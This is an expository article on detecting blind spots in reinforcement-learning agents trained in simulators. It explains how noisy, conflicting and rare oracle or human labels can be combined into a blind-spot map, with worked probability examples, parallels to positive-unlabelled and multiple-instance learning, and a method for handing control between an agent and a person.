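# Learning an agent's blind spots from noisy, conflicting and rare human labels

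## What a blind spot is and what the labels are meant to reveal

Reinforcement learning trains software to act by trial and error. The program, or agent, takes actions, receives numerical rewards, and gradually learns a policy, which is a rule that picks an action for each situation. Early trials go badly, and crashing real cars and robots is expensive, so developers often train the agent in a simulator and then use the finished policy in the real world. No simulator includes everything that matters in the real world. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, regard some incompleteness as inevitable in any model of a complex setting, and attribute unexpected, undesirable effects of an agent's actions to it. A blind spot is one such failure, in which the agent acts wrongly because it cannot tell a dangerous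 situation from a safe one.

The usual example of a blind spot involves a driving agent trained in a simulator with ordinary traffic but no emergency vehicles. The agent learns to keep its lane, turn and stop. On a real road, it registers an approaching ambulance as a large white car and drives on when it should pull over. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) introduced the problem with this case, and *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2020) extended the method and the experiments. *Identifying artificial intelligence "blind spots"*, a plain-language account from MIT's computer science laboratory (CSAIL), adds that the car may lack the sensors to tell an ambulance from a large white car.

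Blind spots are harder to find than ordinary uncertainty because the agent gives no warning of them. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) makes this distinction for classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. A "known unknown" is an input that the classifier gets wrong with low confidence, so a developer can look for such errors by checking low-confidence outputs. An "unknown unknown" is an input that it gets wrong with high confidence, so the confidence score is of little use in finding it. Novelty detectors do not help much either, because they need features that set the new case apart, and to the driving agent an ambulance is a familiar object. *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (2025) studies an agent that becomes aware of an unknown state as soon as it reaches one, whereas the driving agent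 could pass a hundred ambulances and record each one as a white car.

### The definition

The real-world state is the full situation, including features the agent cannot perceive, such as the fact that the white vehicle is an ambulance. The agent state is the situation as the agent perceives it. (The 2018 paper calls this the "simulator state", and the 2020 paper calls it the "agent observation".) Each real-world state maps to exactly one agent state, but several real-world states can map to the same one, which is called perceptual aliasing. The agent's policy takes only the agent state as input, so the agent does the same thing in every real-world state that shares an agent state.

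The agent needs an oracle, a person or system that sees the real-world state, to notice the difference and supply labels. The oracle can also be a second machine with better or complementary sensors. Ramakrishnan and colleagues mention lidar, which senses three-dimensional shape but not colour, as a complement to cameras. Formally, their oracle consists of a real-world policy, which it follows when it demonstrates the task, and an acceptable function, A(s, a), which returns 0 if action a is acceptable in real-world state s and 1 if it is an error.

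With these pieces the definition is short. Write π(o) for the action that the agent's policy picks in agent state o. Then o is a blind spot, B(o) = 1, if

$$\exists\, s \in S_{\text{real}} \ \text{ such that } s \text{ maps to } o \text{ and } A(s, \pi(o)) = 1.$$

In words, the agent's chosen action is unacceptable in at least one real-world state that maps to the agent state. (Both papers leave the condition "s maps to o" out of the printed formula and supply it in the sentence that follows.)

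An agent state is a blind spot if the agent's action is unacceptable in even one of the real situations that look the same to it. If one in a thousand of the vehicles that look like large white cars is an ambulance, the state is a blind spot, just as it would be if half of them were. The definition doesn't depend on how often the error occurs or, once the oracle has judged the action unacceptable, on how serious it is. It does depend on what the agent does. An agent that pulled over for every large white vehicle would still be unable to tell ambulances from cars, but it would have no blind spot here if the oracle accepted the needless stops.

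The labels don't fit this definition neatly, because an oracle's label judges a single encounter, and so a single real-world state. The agent can record that label only under the agent state it perceived at the time, together with labels from other encounters that looked the same. The labels are meant to reveal a fact about this whole group, including encounters the oracle has never judged. Correct labels within a group can contradict each other, because encounters that look the same to the agent can come from different real-world states.

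### Why learn a map and leave the policy alone

Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue against retraining an agent after an error if its perception stays the same. The car must pull over and stop for the ambulance but continue at the speed limit for the ordinary white car. A policy that receives the same input in both cases must respond the same way in both, even after more simulator training. Retraining could at best find the response that does the least harm on average, and a bad update could replace one dangerous behavior with another.

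Developers could instead add the missing feature, but often they do not know what it is, and they cannot write it in beforehand when a neural network learns its own representation of the world. They can repair the representation after they find the blind spots. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a system for a later stage of this work, which identifies the features that received too little supervision from human teachers and requests demonstrations aimed at them. A robot can only ask about features it can represent, so the driving agent, which has no feature for "ambulance", could not ask about ambulances in this way.

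The aim is a map that assigns every agent state a probability of being a blind spot, leaving the policy unchanged. When the agent enters a state with a high enough probability, it asks the oracle for an action instead of following its policy. Because the agent cannot distinguish ambulances from white cars, as the oracle can, even a perfect map produces queries about white cars, and most of those queries will be unnecessary.

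Current AI agents still struggle to ask for human help at the right moment. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), which tests this skill, attributes failures to ambiguity that the models do not detect or do not act on, and reports that rewarding well-aimed questions during training improved their judgement. This training requires some sign of the ambiguity in the model's input, and a map of blind spots has a similar requirement.

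### The assumption that makes the map possible

The oracle will label only a small fraction of the agent states, and the map has to cover the rest. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore assume that blind spots correlate with features the agent perceives. The agent has no feature for emergency vehicles, but it perceives size and colour, and emergency vehicles may tend to have a certain size or colour. A learner that receives a few "unacceptable" labels near large white vehicles can then raise its estimate that other agent states with such vehicles are blind spots.

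Lakkaraju and colleagues relied on an earlier form of the same idea. In their example, developers train a classifier on pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Colour perfectly separates the dogs from the cats in these pictures, so the classifier may learn only colour and then label a white dog as a cat with high confidence. The errors share a pattern, so finding a few of them helps an oracle find more. Lakkaraju and colleagues write that this works only if the available features are informative enough to characterise the errors. Otherwise, they argue, no learning algorithm can do better than "blind search". They cite the no free lunch theorem, a result in optimisation theory that no search method outperforms another when averaged over all possible problems.

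The driving agent has a harder problem than the classifier. The pictures of dogs contain the shape of the nose and the presence of whiskers, which the classifier failed to use, but the agent lacks the relevant feature altogether and has to rely on proxies for it. A follow-up, *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2019), considers a milder problem, in which the agent can perceive the relevant features but learned in simulation to ignore them. The paper notes that the feature set need not be complete, but that the more strongly it correlates with the blind spots, the better the resulting model will be.

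Suppose the assumption fails, and blind spots are scattered over the agent states with no relation to size, colour, position or anything else the agent perceives. The labels would still be evidence about the agent states they were given for. But for every unlabelled agent state, the best available estimate would be the same blind-spot rate, the share of all agent states that are blind spots. The agent would have no reason to query in one unlabelled state rather than another.

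### Two games and a simulated oracle

The 2018 and 2020 experiments use two small video games. Each game has a training version, which serves as the simulator, and an altered version, which stands in for the real world.

In Catcher, a fruit falls straight down the screen at constant speed, and the agent can move a paddle left or right along the bottom or keep it still. The agent's state consists of three numbers: the horizontal position of the paddle and the horizontal and vertical positions of the fruit. In training, the reward is the width of the screen minus the horizontal distance between paddle and fruit, so the agent learns to get underneath. The altered version is identical on the left half of the screen, but on the right half some fruits are "bad". For a bad fruit, the reward grows with horizontal distance, and the agent receives an additional penalty of −100 if the paddle is directly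 in line with the fruit. The state does not include the type of fruit, so on the right half the agent moves towards every fruit, including the bad ones.

The correlation assumption holds in Catcher by design, because bad fruits fall only on the right and the agent perceives the fruit's horizontal position. A learner can discover that the right half is dangerous without knowing what a bad fruit is. The results in this game therefore come from a setting with an unusually reliable proxy for danger, and an agent on real roads may not have one as reliable.

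The other game is a variant of Flappy Bird, in which the agent steers a bird through gaps between pipes by either flying up or doing nothing and letting gravity pull it down. The agent state consists of five numbers: the heights of the top pipe, the bottom pipe and the bird, the bird's velocity, and the distance to the pipe. The bird gains 10 points for passing a pipe and loses 10 for crashing. In training it also gains 0.1 whenever it flies above a certain height, so it learns to stay high and swoop down when the gap is low. The altered version has steel and copper pipes, but the agent cannot perceive the material. The bird should behave as before around steel pipes. Copper pipes close to the ground can cause heavy wind, so the bird should fly low near them, gaining 0.1 if it does and losing 100 if it flies high.

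In both games, the labels came from an oracle rather than a person. To build it, Ramakrishnan and colleagues trained a separate agent on the altered version, where it could see the hidden feature, and took its Q-values. An action's Q-value is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts optimally afterwards. For every real-world state, they computed each action's shortfall, the difference between its Q-value and the highest Q-value in that state. They sorted all the shortfalls from smallest to largest and chose a cut-off. Only actions with a shortfall below the cut-off were labelled acceptable.

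As an invented example, suppose a bad fruit is falling just to the right of the paddle, and the Q-values are 40 for going left, 37 for staying and −60 for going right. The shortfalls from the best action are then 0, 3 and 100. A strict oracle accepts only the best action, going left. A lenient oracle with a cut-off of 20 also accepts staying and rejects only going right.

The strict oracle in the experiments needs no percentile because it accepts only the optimal action. The lenient oracle's cut-off was the 0.95 percentile of the shortfalls in Catcher and the 0.7 percentile in Flappy Bird, so it rejects roughly the worst 5 per cent and 30 per cent of all possible mistakes, respectively. These are shares of the possible mistakes across all states and actions, not of the mistakes the agent makes in play. Ramakrishnan and colleagues chose these values because the resulting verdicts seemed intuitive,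 for instance that being too close to a bad fruit is unacceptable.

The definition of a blind spot depends on the acceptable function, so changing the oracle changes the set of blind spots. There are fewer under the lenient oracle. The agent and the lenient oracle also more often choose different actions that are both acceptable, which matters when the labels come from demonstrations. Scores obtained with the two oracles therefore measure performance on somewhat different problems. Unlike people, both oracles apply their cut-off without mistakes or delay, and the 2020 paper leaves trials with human users to future work.

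### From labels to a detector

The method has four steps. First, the agent collects labels, up to a fixed budget, either from corrections, where it acts and the oracle interrupts unacceptable actions, or from demonstrations, where the oracle acts and the agent compares each action with the one it would have taken. Second, a statistical procedure called Dawid–Skene combines the conflicting labels on each agent state into one label with a degree of confidence. Third, the researchers train a random forest, a classifier that combines the outputs of many decision trees, on these combined labels so that it can predict blind spots in agent states without labels. They repeat the rare blind-spot examples before training so that the safe ones do not dominate the training data. Finally, they set a threshold, the score above which an agent state counts as a blind spot and the agent will query the oracle.

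The researchers built both the altered games and the oracle, so they can work out which agent states are blind spots and check the detector against that list. Precision is the share of declared blind spots that are real, and when it is low, the oracle answers many needless queries. Recall is the share of real blind spots that the detector declares, and when it is low, the agent keeps making errors in the blind spots the detector missed.

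## Why correct labels contradict each other

Even an oracle that never makes mistakes will give contradictory labels, because it judges ambulances and ordinary white cars differently while the agent sees them as the same state. Demonstrations are also ambiguous, because they show the agent only what the oracle did, and the agent has to guess whether its own choice would also have been acceptable. Human labelers add their own mistakes to these problems.

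### Representation noise

When the same agent state receives both 0 and 1 labels in this way, the result is representation noise, which Ramakrishnan and colleagues call "state representation noise". Each label is correct for its own encounter, so the word "noise" can mislead. But a perfect label for a blind spot would be 1 every time, whatever the vehicle. If nine in ten of the vehicles are ordinary cars, nine in ten of the labels the agent receives will be 0 instead.

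Only the acceptable labels are noisy. In a safe agent state, the agent's action is acceptable in every real-world state that maps to it, so a correct oracle never rejects it. A single unacceptable label therefore proves that the agent state is a blind spot, and Ramakrishnan and colleagues call it a "perfect signal". Acceptable labels can't prove that a state is safe, however many there are, because the next white vehicle could still be an ambulance. Majority voting is therefore a poor way to combine the labels. Given 99 acceptable labels and one unacceptable label, it would classify the state as safe even though the state is certainly a blind spot.

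Ecologists face the same asymmetry when they survey sites for a rare animal. A sighting confirms that the species occupies the site, but the lack of one doesn't prove that the species is absent (*Spatial occupancy models for data collected on stream networks*, 2024).

### How much a run of acceptable labels is worth

Acceptable labels cannot prove safety, but they do make it more likely. Let π be the blind-spot rate (a plain number here, unlike the policy π(o) in the definition), and let q be the share of encounters in a blind spot in which the agent's action is unacceptable. Assume for now that q is the same in every blind spot and that encounters are independent. A blind spot then produces n acceptable labels in a row with probability (1−q)ⁿ, and a safe state does so with probability 1. Bayes' rule combines these probabilities with the blind-spot rate to give the chance that a state with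 n acceptable labels and no unacceptable ones is still a blind spot:

$$P(\text{blind spot} \mid n \text{ acceptable labels}) = \frac{\pi(1-q)^n}{\pi(1-q)^n + 1 - \pi}.$$

Suppose 100 of an agent's 1,000 states are blind spots (π = 0.1), and each encounter in a blind spot has a 10 per cent chance of producing an unacceptable label (q = 0.1). After ten encounters in each state, about 65 of the blind spots have produced at least one unacceptable label. The other 35 have only acceptable labels, as do the 900 safe states, so about 3.7 per cent of the states with only acceptable labels are blind spots. It takes 23 acceptable labels per state to bring that share below 1 per cent.

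Each acceptable label multiplies the odds of a blind spot by 1−q, where q is the fraction of encounters with a blind spot in which the agent goes wrong. A label therefore halves the odds if q is 0.5 but barely changes them if q is 0.001. The following values all assume a blind-spot rate of 0.1.

| Share of encounters that go wrong in a blind spot (q) | Chance of a blind spot after 10 acceptable labels | Acceptable labels needed to go below 1% |
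|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.01% | 4 |
| 1 in 10 | 3.7% | 23 |
| 1 in 100 | 9.1% | 239 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.9% | 2,397 |

The blind-spot rate has a milder effect. With q at 1 in 10, raising the rate from 0.1 to 0.3 increases the number of acceptable labels the agent needs from 23 to 36.

In *Is non-informative Bayesian analysis appropriate for wildlife management*, Lele (2015) derives the same formula for wildlife surveys. Here π is the share of sites that a species occupies, and q is the chance of detecting it on one visit to an occupied site. The model assumes that nobody reports an animal that is not there.

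The inference can work well when its assumptions hold. In *Estimating Distribution of Hidden Objects with Drones*, Martin, Edwards and colleagues (2012) put tennis balls in 329 cells of a 900-cell grid and photographed the grid from a drone in three passes, covering each ball with probability one half on each pass. Simple counts from the photographs reached at most 284 balls, while a model that allowed for missed balls estimated 328. One version of the model also used a simulated temperature gradient that had governed where the balls lay, to estimate which apparently empty cells were more likely to contain one. Features such as size and colour serve a similar purpose for the driving agent. But the balls were visible about half the time, which made them much easier to find than an ambulance among a thousand white cars.

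With few visits, estimates of whether a site is occupied can depend on assumptions that look harmless. Lele reanalysed records of American toads at 27 sites, using three visits to each. Surveyors had found toads at 37 per cent of the sites. Lele fitted the same model with two sets of starting assumptions about π and q, both of which ecologists commonly treat as neutral. The estimated chance that an apparently empty site contained toads was 30 per cent under one set and 67 per cent under the other. The agent must also estimate π and q from its labels, so its estimates could be just as sensitive to the starting assumptions.

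The formula also treats every label as a separate encounter. If the car follows one white van for a minute and the oracle accepts the car's action sixty times, those sixty labels provide little more evidence than one, because they all come from the same van. This problem doesn't arise in Catcher, where the agent state includes the fruit's height. The fruit never stops falling, so each fruit can contribute at most one label to any agent state.

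### Mismatch noise

The agent learns from a correction whether its own action was acceptable, but with a demonstration it can only compare its action with the oracle's. It labels its action "acceptable" if the two match and "unacceptable" if they differ.

When the agent's choice matches the oracle's, that is reliable evidence that the choice was acceptable, since an oracle that never errs takes only acceptable actions. A mismatch is weaker evidence that the agent's choice was unacceptable, because a situation can allow several acceptable actions. For example, the oracle might change lanes behind a cyclist where the agent would have slowed down. Both actions could be fine, but the agent would still record its own choice as unacceptable. Ramakrishnan and colleagues call this "action mismatch noise".

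Mismatch noise puts "unacceptable" labels on safe states, whereas representation noise puts "acceptable" labels on blind spots. An agent that treated every mismatch as evidence of a blind spot would wrongly flag many safe states and ask for help it did not need.

Mismatch noise makes an unacceptable label much weaker evidence of a blind spot. Suppose π and q are still 0.1, and the oracle acts differently in one in ten of the encounters where the agent's action is acceptable. A safe state then produces an unacceptable label 10 per cent of the time, and a blind spot does so 19 per cent of the time, with 10 points from real errors and 9 from harmless differences. One unacceptable label raises the chance of a blind spot from 10 per cent to only about 17 per cent, compared with 100 per cent without mismatch noise. Acceptable labels are as informative as before, because they become rarer by the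 same factor in safe states and blind spots. Each one still multiplies the odds of a blind spot by 0.9.

A lenient oracle produces more mismatch noise than a strict one. In Catcher, suppose a bad fruit is still far from the paddle. The oracle moves further away, while the agent mistakes it for a good fruit and would move towards it. A strict oracle regards the agent's move as an error, so the "unacceptable" label from this mismatch is correct. A lenient oracle accepts the move because the paddle can still get clear later with little loss, so the same label is wrong. With a strict oracle, a mismatch can produce a wrong label only if two actions tie for best.

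Mismatches between the agent's and the oracle's actions are unevenly distributed across safe states. On the left half of Catcher, where the altered game is identical to training, a fully trained agent and an optimal oracle always choose the same action, so safe states there receive only "acceptable" labels. Ramakrishnan and colleagues observed that safe states on the right half can receive both labels. They also tested an agent whose training was stopped early. In many safe states, this agent always took an inferior but acceptable action while the oracle always took the best one, so those states received only "unacceptable" labels, and more demonstrations from the same oracle would not have changed that.

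### Five ways to collect labels

Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2018) compare five types of feedback. Three are corrections, demonstrations, and demonstrations with a review, in which the agent asks the oracle about every action on which the two differed. The other two use randomly drawn states, one with a direct verdict on the agent's action and one without. These two serve only for comparison, since the researchers concede that a person would not realistically give feedback at random states.

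| Feedback type | How the agent obtains a label | Representation noise | Mismatch noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections | The agent acts and the oracle interrupts unacceptable actions; silence counts as acceptance | Yes | No |
| Demonstrations without review | The oracle acts and the agent records every difference as unacceptable | Yes | Yes |
| Demonstrations with review | The oracle acts, then judges the agent's choice wherever the two differed | Yes | No |
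| Random states without review | The oracle gives its own action in a random state and the agent records every difference as unacceptable | Yes | Yes |
| Random states with review | The oracle judges the agent's action in a random state | Yes | No |

All five types of feedback carry representation noise, because no way of asking the oracle gives the agent the feature it lacks. A review removes mismatch noise but requires extra questions. It also ensures that a safe state never receives an unacceptable label. When the feedback has no mismatch noise, Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore fix the probability of an unacceptable label in a safe state at zero when they combine the labels. Otherwise, they estimate that probability from the data. Cleaner labels do not guarantee a better detector, because the types of feedback also differ in which states they cover.

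### The parallel with positive-unlabelled learning

Without mismatch noise, the labels have the same structure as those in a previously studied machine-learning problem. *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Elkan and Noto, 2008) considers a database of proteins involved in sending signals across cell membranes. Every protein in the database is a positive example. A protein outside it might be irrelevant, or it might belong there but not have been added yet, so the learner has no confirmed negative examples.

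The parallel follows from the definitions, though Elkan and Noto don't draw it because the blind-spot papers came a decade later. An agent state with at least one unacceptable label corresponds to a protein in the database, and a state with only acceptable labels corresponds to a protein outside it, which is unlabelled rather than negative.

The mathematics also agrees. Elkan and Noto write c for the probability that a positive example has a label. For a blind spot, this is the probability of at least one unacceptable label in n encounters, or c = 1−(1−q)ⁿ. (*Two-stage approaches to the analysis of occupancy data I* (2018) uses the same expression for the chance of at least one sighting at an occupied site.) Let g be the probability that an example has a label. An unlabelled example is then positive with probability

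$$w = \frac{1-c}{c}\cdot\frac{g}{1-g}.$$

If nothing else distinguishes the agent states, g equals cπ. Substituting for c and g then turns this expression into the formula for acceptable labels. With ten encounters and π = q = 0.1, c is about 0.65, g is about 0.065 and w is again 3.7 per cent.

Elkan and Noto enter each unlabelled example in the training data twice, once as a positive with weight w and once as a negative with weight 1−w, so the learner doesn't treat a missing label as proof that the example is negative. They also show that a classifier trained to separate labelled from unlabelled examples ranks all examples in the right order, even if c is unknown. An agent could use this ranking to find the most suspicious states, but it would need c to turn the scores into probabilities.

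These results assume that every positive example is equally likely to be labelled, which is not true of blind spots. A state that the agent enters often, or in which it often goes wrong, is more likely to receive an "unacceptable" label. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) points out that labelled examples may be the ones that are easier to obtain or more obviously positive. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) instead lets the chance of a label depend on some of an example's attributes. This would help when the agent visits some states more than others, because it can count its visits to each state.

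Differences in q are harder to handle. Suppose half of the blind spots go wrong in 19 per cent of encounters and the other half in 1 per cent, so that the average is still 10 per cent. After 23 acceptable labels, the chance of a blind spot is 4.3 per cent, whereas the formula with a single q of 0.1 gives just under 1 per cent. The blind spots that go wrong often are usually found early, and those that remain are mostly ones that rarely go wrong, which acceptable labels do little to rule out. An agent that relied on the average would be too confident that the states with the longest runs of acceptable labels were safe.

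### The parallel with multiple-instance learning

The definition of a blind spot also closely resembles the multiple instance problem. *Solving the multiple instance problem with axis-parallel rectangles* (Dietterich, Lathrop and Lozano-Pérez, 1997) illustrates this problem with a locksmith who must work out the shape of the key to a supply room. The staff hand over whole key chains, and the locksmith knows that one key on each chain opens the door but not which one. The paper's real application was predicting whether a molecule smells of musk. A molecule can take many shapes, and it counts as active if at least one of them fits the binding site.

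In both problems, a group is positive if at least one of its members is positive. A key chain corresponds to an agent state, and a key to a real-world state. The locksmith knows whether the chain is positive and has to infer which keys are, while the agent receives labels for some of the keys and has to infer the chain's label from them. The locksmith can also examine every key, but the agent can't tell the keys on a chain apart and may never encounter some of them. Methods built for the locksmith's problem therefore do not carry over directly, but doubts about the "at least one" rule apply to both problems.

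### Whether one bad encounter should be enough

An agent state is a blind spot by definition even if the agent's action there is unacceptable only once in a million encounters. A perfect map would give that state a probability of 1, the same as a state in which the agent goes wrong half the time, so the agent would ask for help in both. In the first state, it would ask about a million times for every error it avoided.

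Labels would also be almost useless for telling such a state from a safe one. If 10 per cent of states are blind spots, a thousand "acceptable" labels would lower the chance that a state is one only to 9.99 per cent, and it would take about 2.4 million to bring it below 1 per cent. In a rich enough world, nearly every agent state could have this problem. Almost any road scene has some rare version in which driving on is wrong, such as when a child is about to run out from behind a parked van. If nearly every agent state is a blind spot, the agent can't use the map to decide where to ask.

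In multiple-instance learning, *Kernel Self-Attention in Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (2020) similarly argues that the "at least one" rule is too strict for many real problems. One of its examples is a gut biopsy score that requires immune cells to have invaded more than half of the crypts, small glands in the gut lining. A common alternative counts a group as positive only if the number of positive members exceeds a threshold. *Training image classifiers using Semi-Weak Label Data* (2021) presents this rule as a response to label noise.

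For the agent, the equivalent would be to call a state a blind spot only if q exceeds some limit, such as 1 per cent. Acceptable labels could then do more to establish safety. *Detectability and impact of repetitive surveys on threatened West African crocodylians* uses a formula for the number of visits without a sighting that justify concluding that a species is absent:

$$N = \frac{\log(1-CL)}{\log(1-p)},$$

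where p is the chance of detection per visit and CL is the desired probability of at least one sighting if the species is present. With p at 1 per cent and CL at 95 per cent, N is 299. An agent state with 299 acceptable labels and no unacceptable ones would therefore pass the 1 per cent limit at that level of confidence. The price is that one unacceptable label would no longer settle anything, because the error might be rarer than the limit allows.

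A frequency threshold also makes the definition depend on place and time. White vehicles are more likely to be ambulances near a hospital than on a country road, so the same agent state could be a blind spot near the hospital but not on the road. The "at least one" rule avoids this because it depends only on whether a harmful case exists. It is also safer when errors are serious and nobody knows how often they occur.

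Neither rule distinguishes an error that wastes a few seconds from one that kills somebody. The oracle's cut-off takes some account of how bad an error is, but only to sort individual actions into acceptable and unacceptable. A fuller approach would multiply q by the loss from an error, and have the agent ask whenever the product exceeds the loss from a query. In the one-in-a-million state, asking would then be worthwhile only if an error were more than a million times as bad as a query. For future work, Ramakrishnan and colleagues suggest that the oracle could give graded ratings instead of yes-or-no verdicts, and that the agent could weigh the loss from a mistake against the loss from asking.

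Weighing the harm of an error against the burden of a query makes the decision more sensible, but the agent would still need a great many labels. If an error is as bad as 10,000 queries, the agent should act alone only where errors are rarer than one in 10,000. To establish this with 95 per cent confidence for a single agent state, it would need about 30,000 labels, all of them acceptable, by the rule of three. In one set of experiments, Ramakrishnan and colleagues used what they call a high budget, which was 50,000 labels for the whole of Catcher.

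## Mistaken, late and missing corrections from people

The oracle described so far never makes mistakes, but a person supervising an agent can interrupt an acceptable action, overlook an error, react too late, or misjudge a situation because of their own blind spot. Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested no human users in their 2018 and 2020 papers, so neither paper shows how well the method handles these errors. The "suboptimal" oracle in the 2020 paper picks at random among acceptable actions, so it never makes a real error.

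A needless correction puts an "unacceptable" label on a state that may be safe. A missed correction puts an "acceptable" label on a blind spot, because the agent treats silence as acceptance. A late correction does both. If the supervisor takes control five seconds after the car should have pulled over for an ambulance, the agent records "unacceptable" for whatever it perceives by then, perhaps an empty road, and "acceptable" for the states in which it was going wrong.

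When a supervisor makes a systematic error, collecting more labels from the same person makes the wrong label look more certain. For example, a supervisor who does not know that drivers must also pull over for unmarked police cars will accept the agent's failure to do so every time.

### How false flags accumulate

The rule that one unacceptable label proves a blind spot breaks down quickly if people sometimes interrupt acceptable actions. If a person wrongly rejects an acceptable action with probability e, independently each time, a safe state with n labels receives at least one unacceptable label with probability

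$$1-(1-e)^n.$$

Suppose a rule flags a state as a blind spot when at least one label marks it as one. With 50 labels per state and an independent 1 per cent chance of error in each, a safe state has a 39.5 per cent chance of being flagged. If 50 of an agent's 1,000 states are blind spots, the rule flags about 375 of the 950 safe states. Even if it also catches all 50 blind spots, fewer than one in eight flagged states is a blind spot.

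Collecting more labels produces more false flags, because one mistake flags a safe state and no number of acceptable labels can clear it. At 100 labels per state, the rule flags 63 per cent of the safe states. To keep false flags down to five with 50 labels per state, the person could make only about one such mistake in 9,500 labels.

An obvious fix is to flag a state only after it receives several "unacceptable" labels. The following figures use the same 1 per cent error rate and 50 labels per state to compare blind spots where the agent often goes wrong with those where it rarely does.

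| Unacceptable labels required | Safe states flagged (of 950) | Blind spots found if 10% of encounters go wrong (of 50) | Blind spots found if 1% of encounters go wrong (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 375 | 50 | 32 |
| 2 | 85 | 49 | 13 |
| 3 | 13 | 46 | 4 |

Requiring three labels removes most false flags and misses few blind spots where errors are frequent. Where errors are rare, it misses nearly all of them, because blind spots receive unacceptable labels about 2 per cent of the time and safe states 1 per cent. The right number of labels therefore depends on how often the person makes mistakes, which the agent has to estimate. The Dawid–Skene method can estimate this rate, but only if developers drop the constraint Ramakrishnan and colleagues impose on corrections, that safe states never receive unacceptable labels.

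When a supervisor misses some errors, a correction still proves that a state is a blind spot, but an acceptable label is weaker evidence that it isn't. If 10 per cent of states are blind spots and the agent errs in 10 per cent of its encounters with one, it needs 23 acceptable labels from a perfect oracle to bring the chance that a state is a blind spot below 1 per cent. If the supervisor misses half of the errors at random, it needs 47. If the supervisor misses every error in a particular state, no number of acceptable labels is enough for that state.

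### Separating the person's errors from the agent's

Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2019) drop the assumption that the person is always right. The agent and the person each know a different part of the world. In their driving example, the agent has trained with trucks but without ambulances, while the person recognises ambulances but is uncomfortable around large trucks. The agent has plenty of simulator data and limited demonstrations from roads where the person is comfortable. The aim is to learn two detectors, one for each party's blind spots, and to give control to whichever is less likely to make an error.

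The method first looks for features that the person uses and the agent learned to ignore. The researchers train a logistic regression model to predict the person's actions and keep the features with non-zero weights. They then remove features one at a time as long as the predictions don't get worse, which leaves only features that add something to those the agent already uses. For example, this process should keep the presence of an ambulance and remove the colour of the trees.

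The researchers use the surviving features to decide whether the agent or the person is wrong when the two would act differently in a demonstration. If an ignored feature is active, such as a nearby ambulance, the mismatch counts as an agent blind spot. If no ignored feature is active, there is no reason to doubt the agent's action, so the action counts as safe and the mismatch as a human error. The researchers also identify human blind spots in the simulator, where they assume that the agent acts optimally. They predict what the person would do in each simulated state, and record a human blind spot if the agent's Q-value for that action is far below the Q-value for its own action.

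This rule can attribute errors to the wrong party. If the person makes a careless mistake while an ambulance happens to be nearby, the mismatch still counts against the agent. If the first step misses the ambulance feature, the agent's errors around ambulances count as human errors, and the person loses control in situations where the agent needs help.

#### Estimating how common each kind of blind spot is

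Simulator data are far more plentiful than demonstrations, so simply pooling the labels would make human blind spots look too common and agent blind spots too rare. The researchers instead divide the real world into three shares: α_a, where the agent has a blind spot; α_h, where the person has one; and α_n, where neither does. They assume that the simulator contains only human blind spots and states that both can handle, and that the demonstrations contain only agent blind spots and states that both can handle. Write u for the share of simulator states labelled as human blind spots and v for the share of demonstration states labelled as agent blind spots. Then

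$$u=\frac{\alpha_h}{\alpha_h+\alpha_n},\qquad v=\frac{\alpha_a}{\alpha_a+\alpha_n},\qquad \alpha_a+\alpha_h+\alpha_n=1.$$

As an invented example, suppose 2,250 of 9,000 simulator states are human blind spots (u = 0.25) and 400 of 1,000 demonstration states are agent blind spots (v = 0.4). The first equation gives α_h = α_n/3, and the second gives α_a = 2α_n/3. Since the shares add up to 1, the person has a blind spot in a sixth of the real world, the agent has one in a third, and neither has one in the remaining half. Pooling all 10,000 states would put the agent's share at only 4 per cent. The researchers oversample the labelled data to match the estimated shares before training the two detectors.

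The equations leave out states that are blind spots for both the agent and the person, a limitation stated in the paper. If such states made up a tenth of the real world, they would appear in neither data set, and the three estimated shares would still add up to 1. Handing over control does not help in these states either. The hand-off rule lets the agent act whenever its estimated chance of a blind spot is no higher than the person's, even if both are high, and the rule includes no option to stop the car.

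#### Results with a simulated person

The 2019 version of Catcher gives each fruit a colour and a size. The agent trains on red and blue fruits of a single size, so it learns to ignore size. The "human" is another agent, trained by Q-learning in the demonstration world, and it sees only blue fruits, some large and some small. Large blue fruits are the agent's blind spots, and small red ones are the human's. The other game is set on a three-lane highway, where the agent has blind spots near ambulances and the human has them near trucks.

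Ramakrishnan and colleagues compared their hand-off with the agent alone, the human alone, and an "optimal" hand-off that was trained in the real-world version of the game to choose between the two policies. In both games, their method earned almost as much reward as the optimal hand-off and more than the agent or the human alone. In the driving game, rewards fell as agent blind spots became more common, because a road crowded with ambulances sometimes leaves neither the agent nor the human a safe action.

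The choice of features was essential. In one test, the trees were green in the simulator and red everywhere else. A version of the method that kept all the features treated the red trees as a sign of agent blind spots, gave the human control in every state, and did no better than the human alone.

In another test in the driving game, the human deviated from its policy at random. Rewards fell as these errors became more frequent, but the method held up better than the alternatives, including the "optimal" hand-off, which had trained with a human who made no random errors. The method counts unexplained mismatches against the human, so it leaves the agent in control when neither party seems to have a blind spot. The result is encouraging for scattered mistakes, but the researchers generated these errors at random, and real people's errors may be less evenly spread.

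### Telling blind spots from carelessness

*A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues, 2021) describes how an observer can infer the causes of errors made by an actor, which can be a person or a machine. The observer sees the full situation and already knows which actions are errors, but must work out which of them come from features the actor cannot perceive and which come from "execution noise", such as carelessness or slow reactions. The first kind calls for better sensors or warning signals, and the second for training or reminders.

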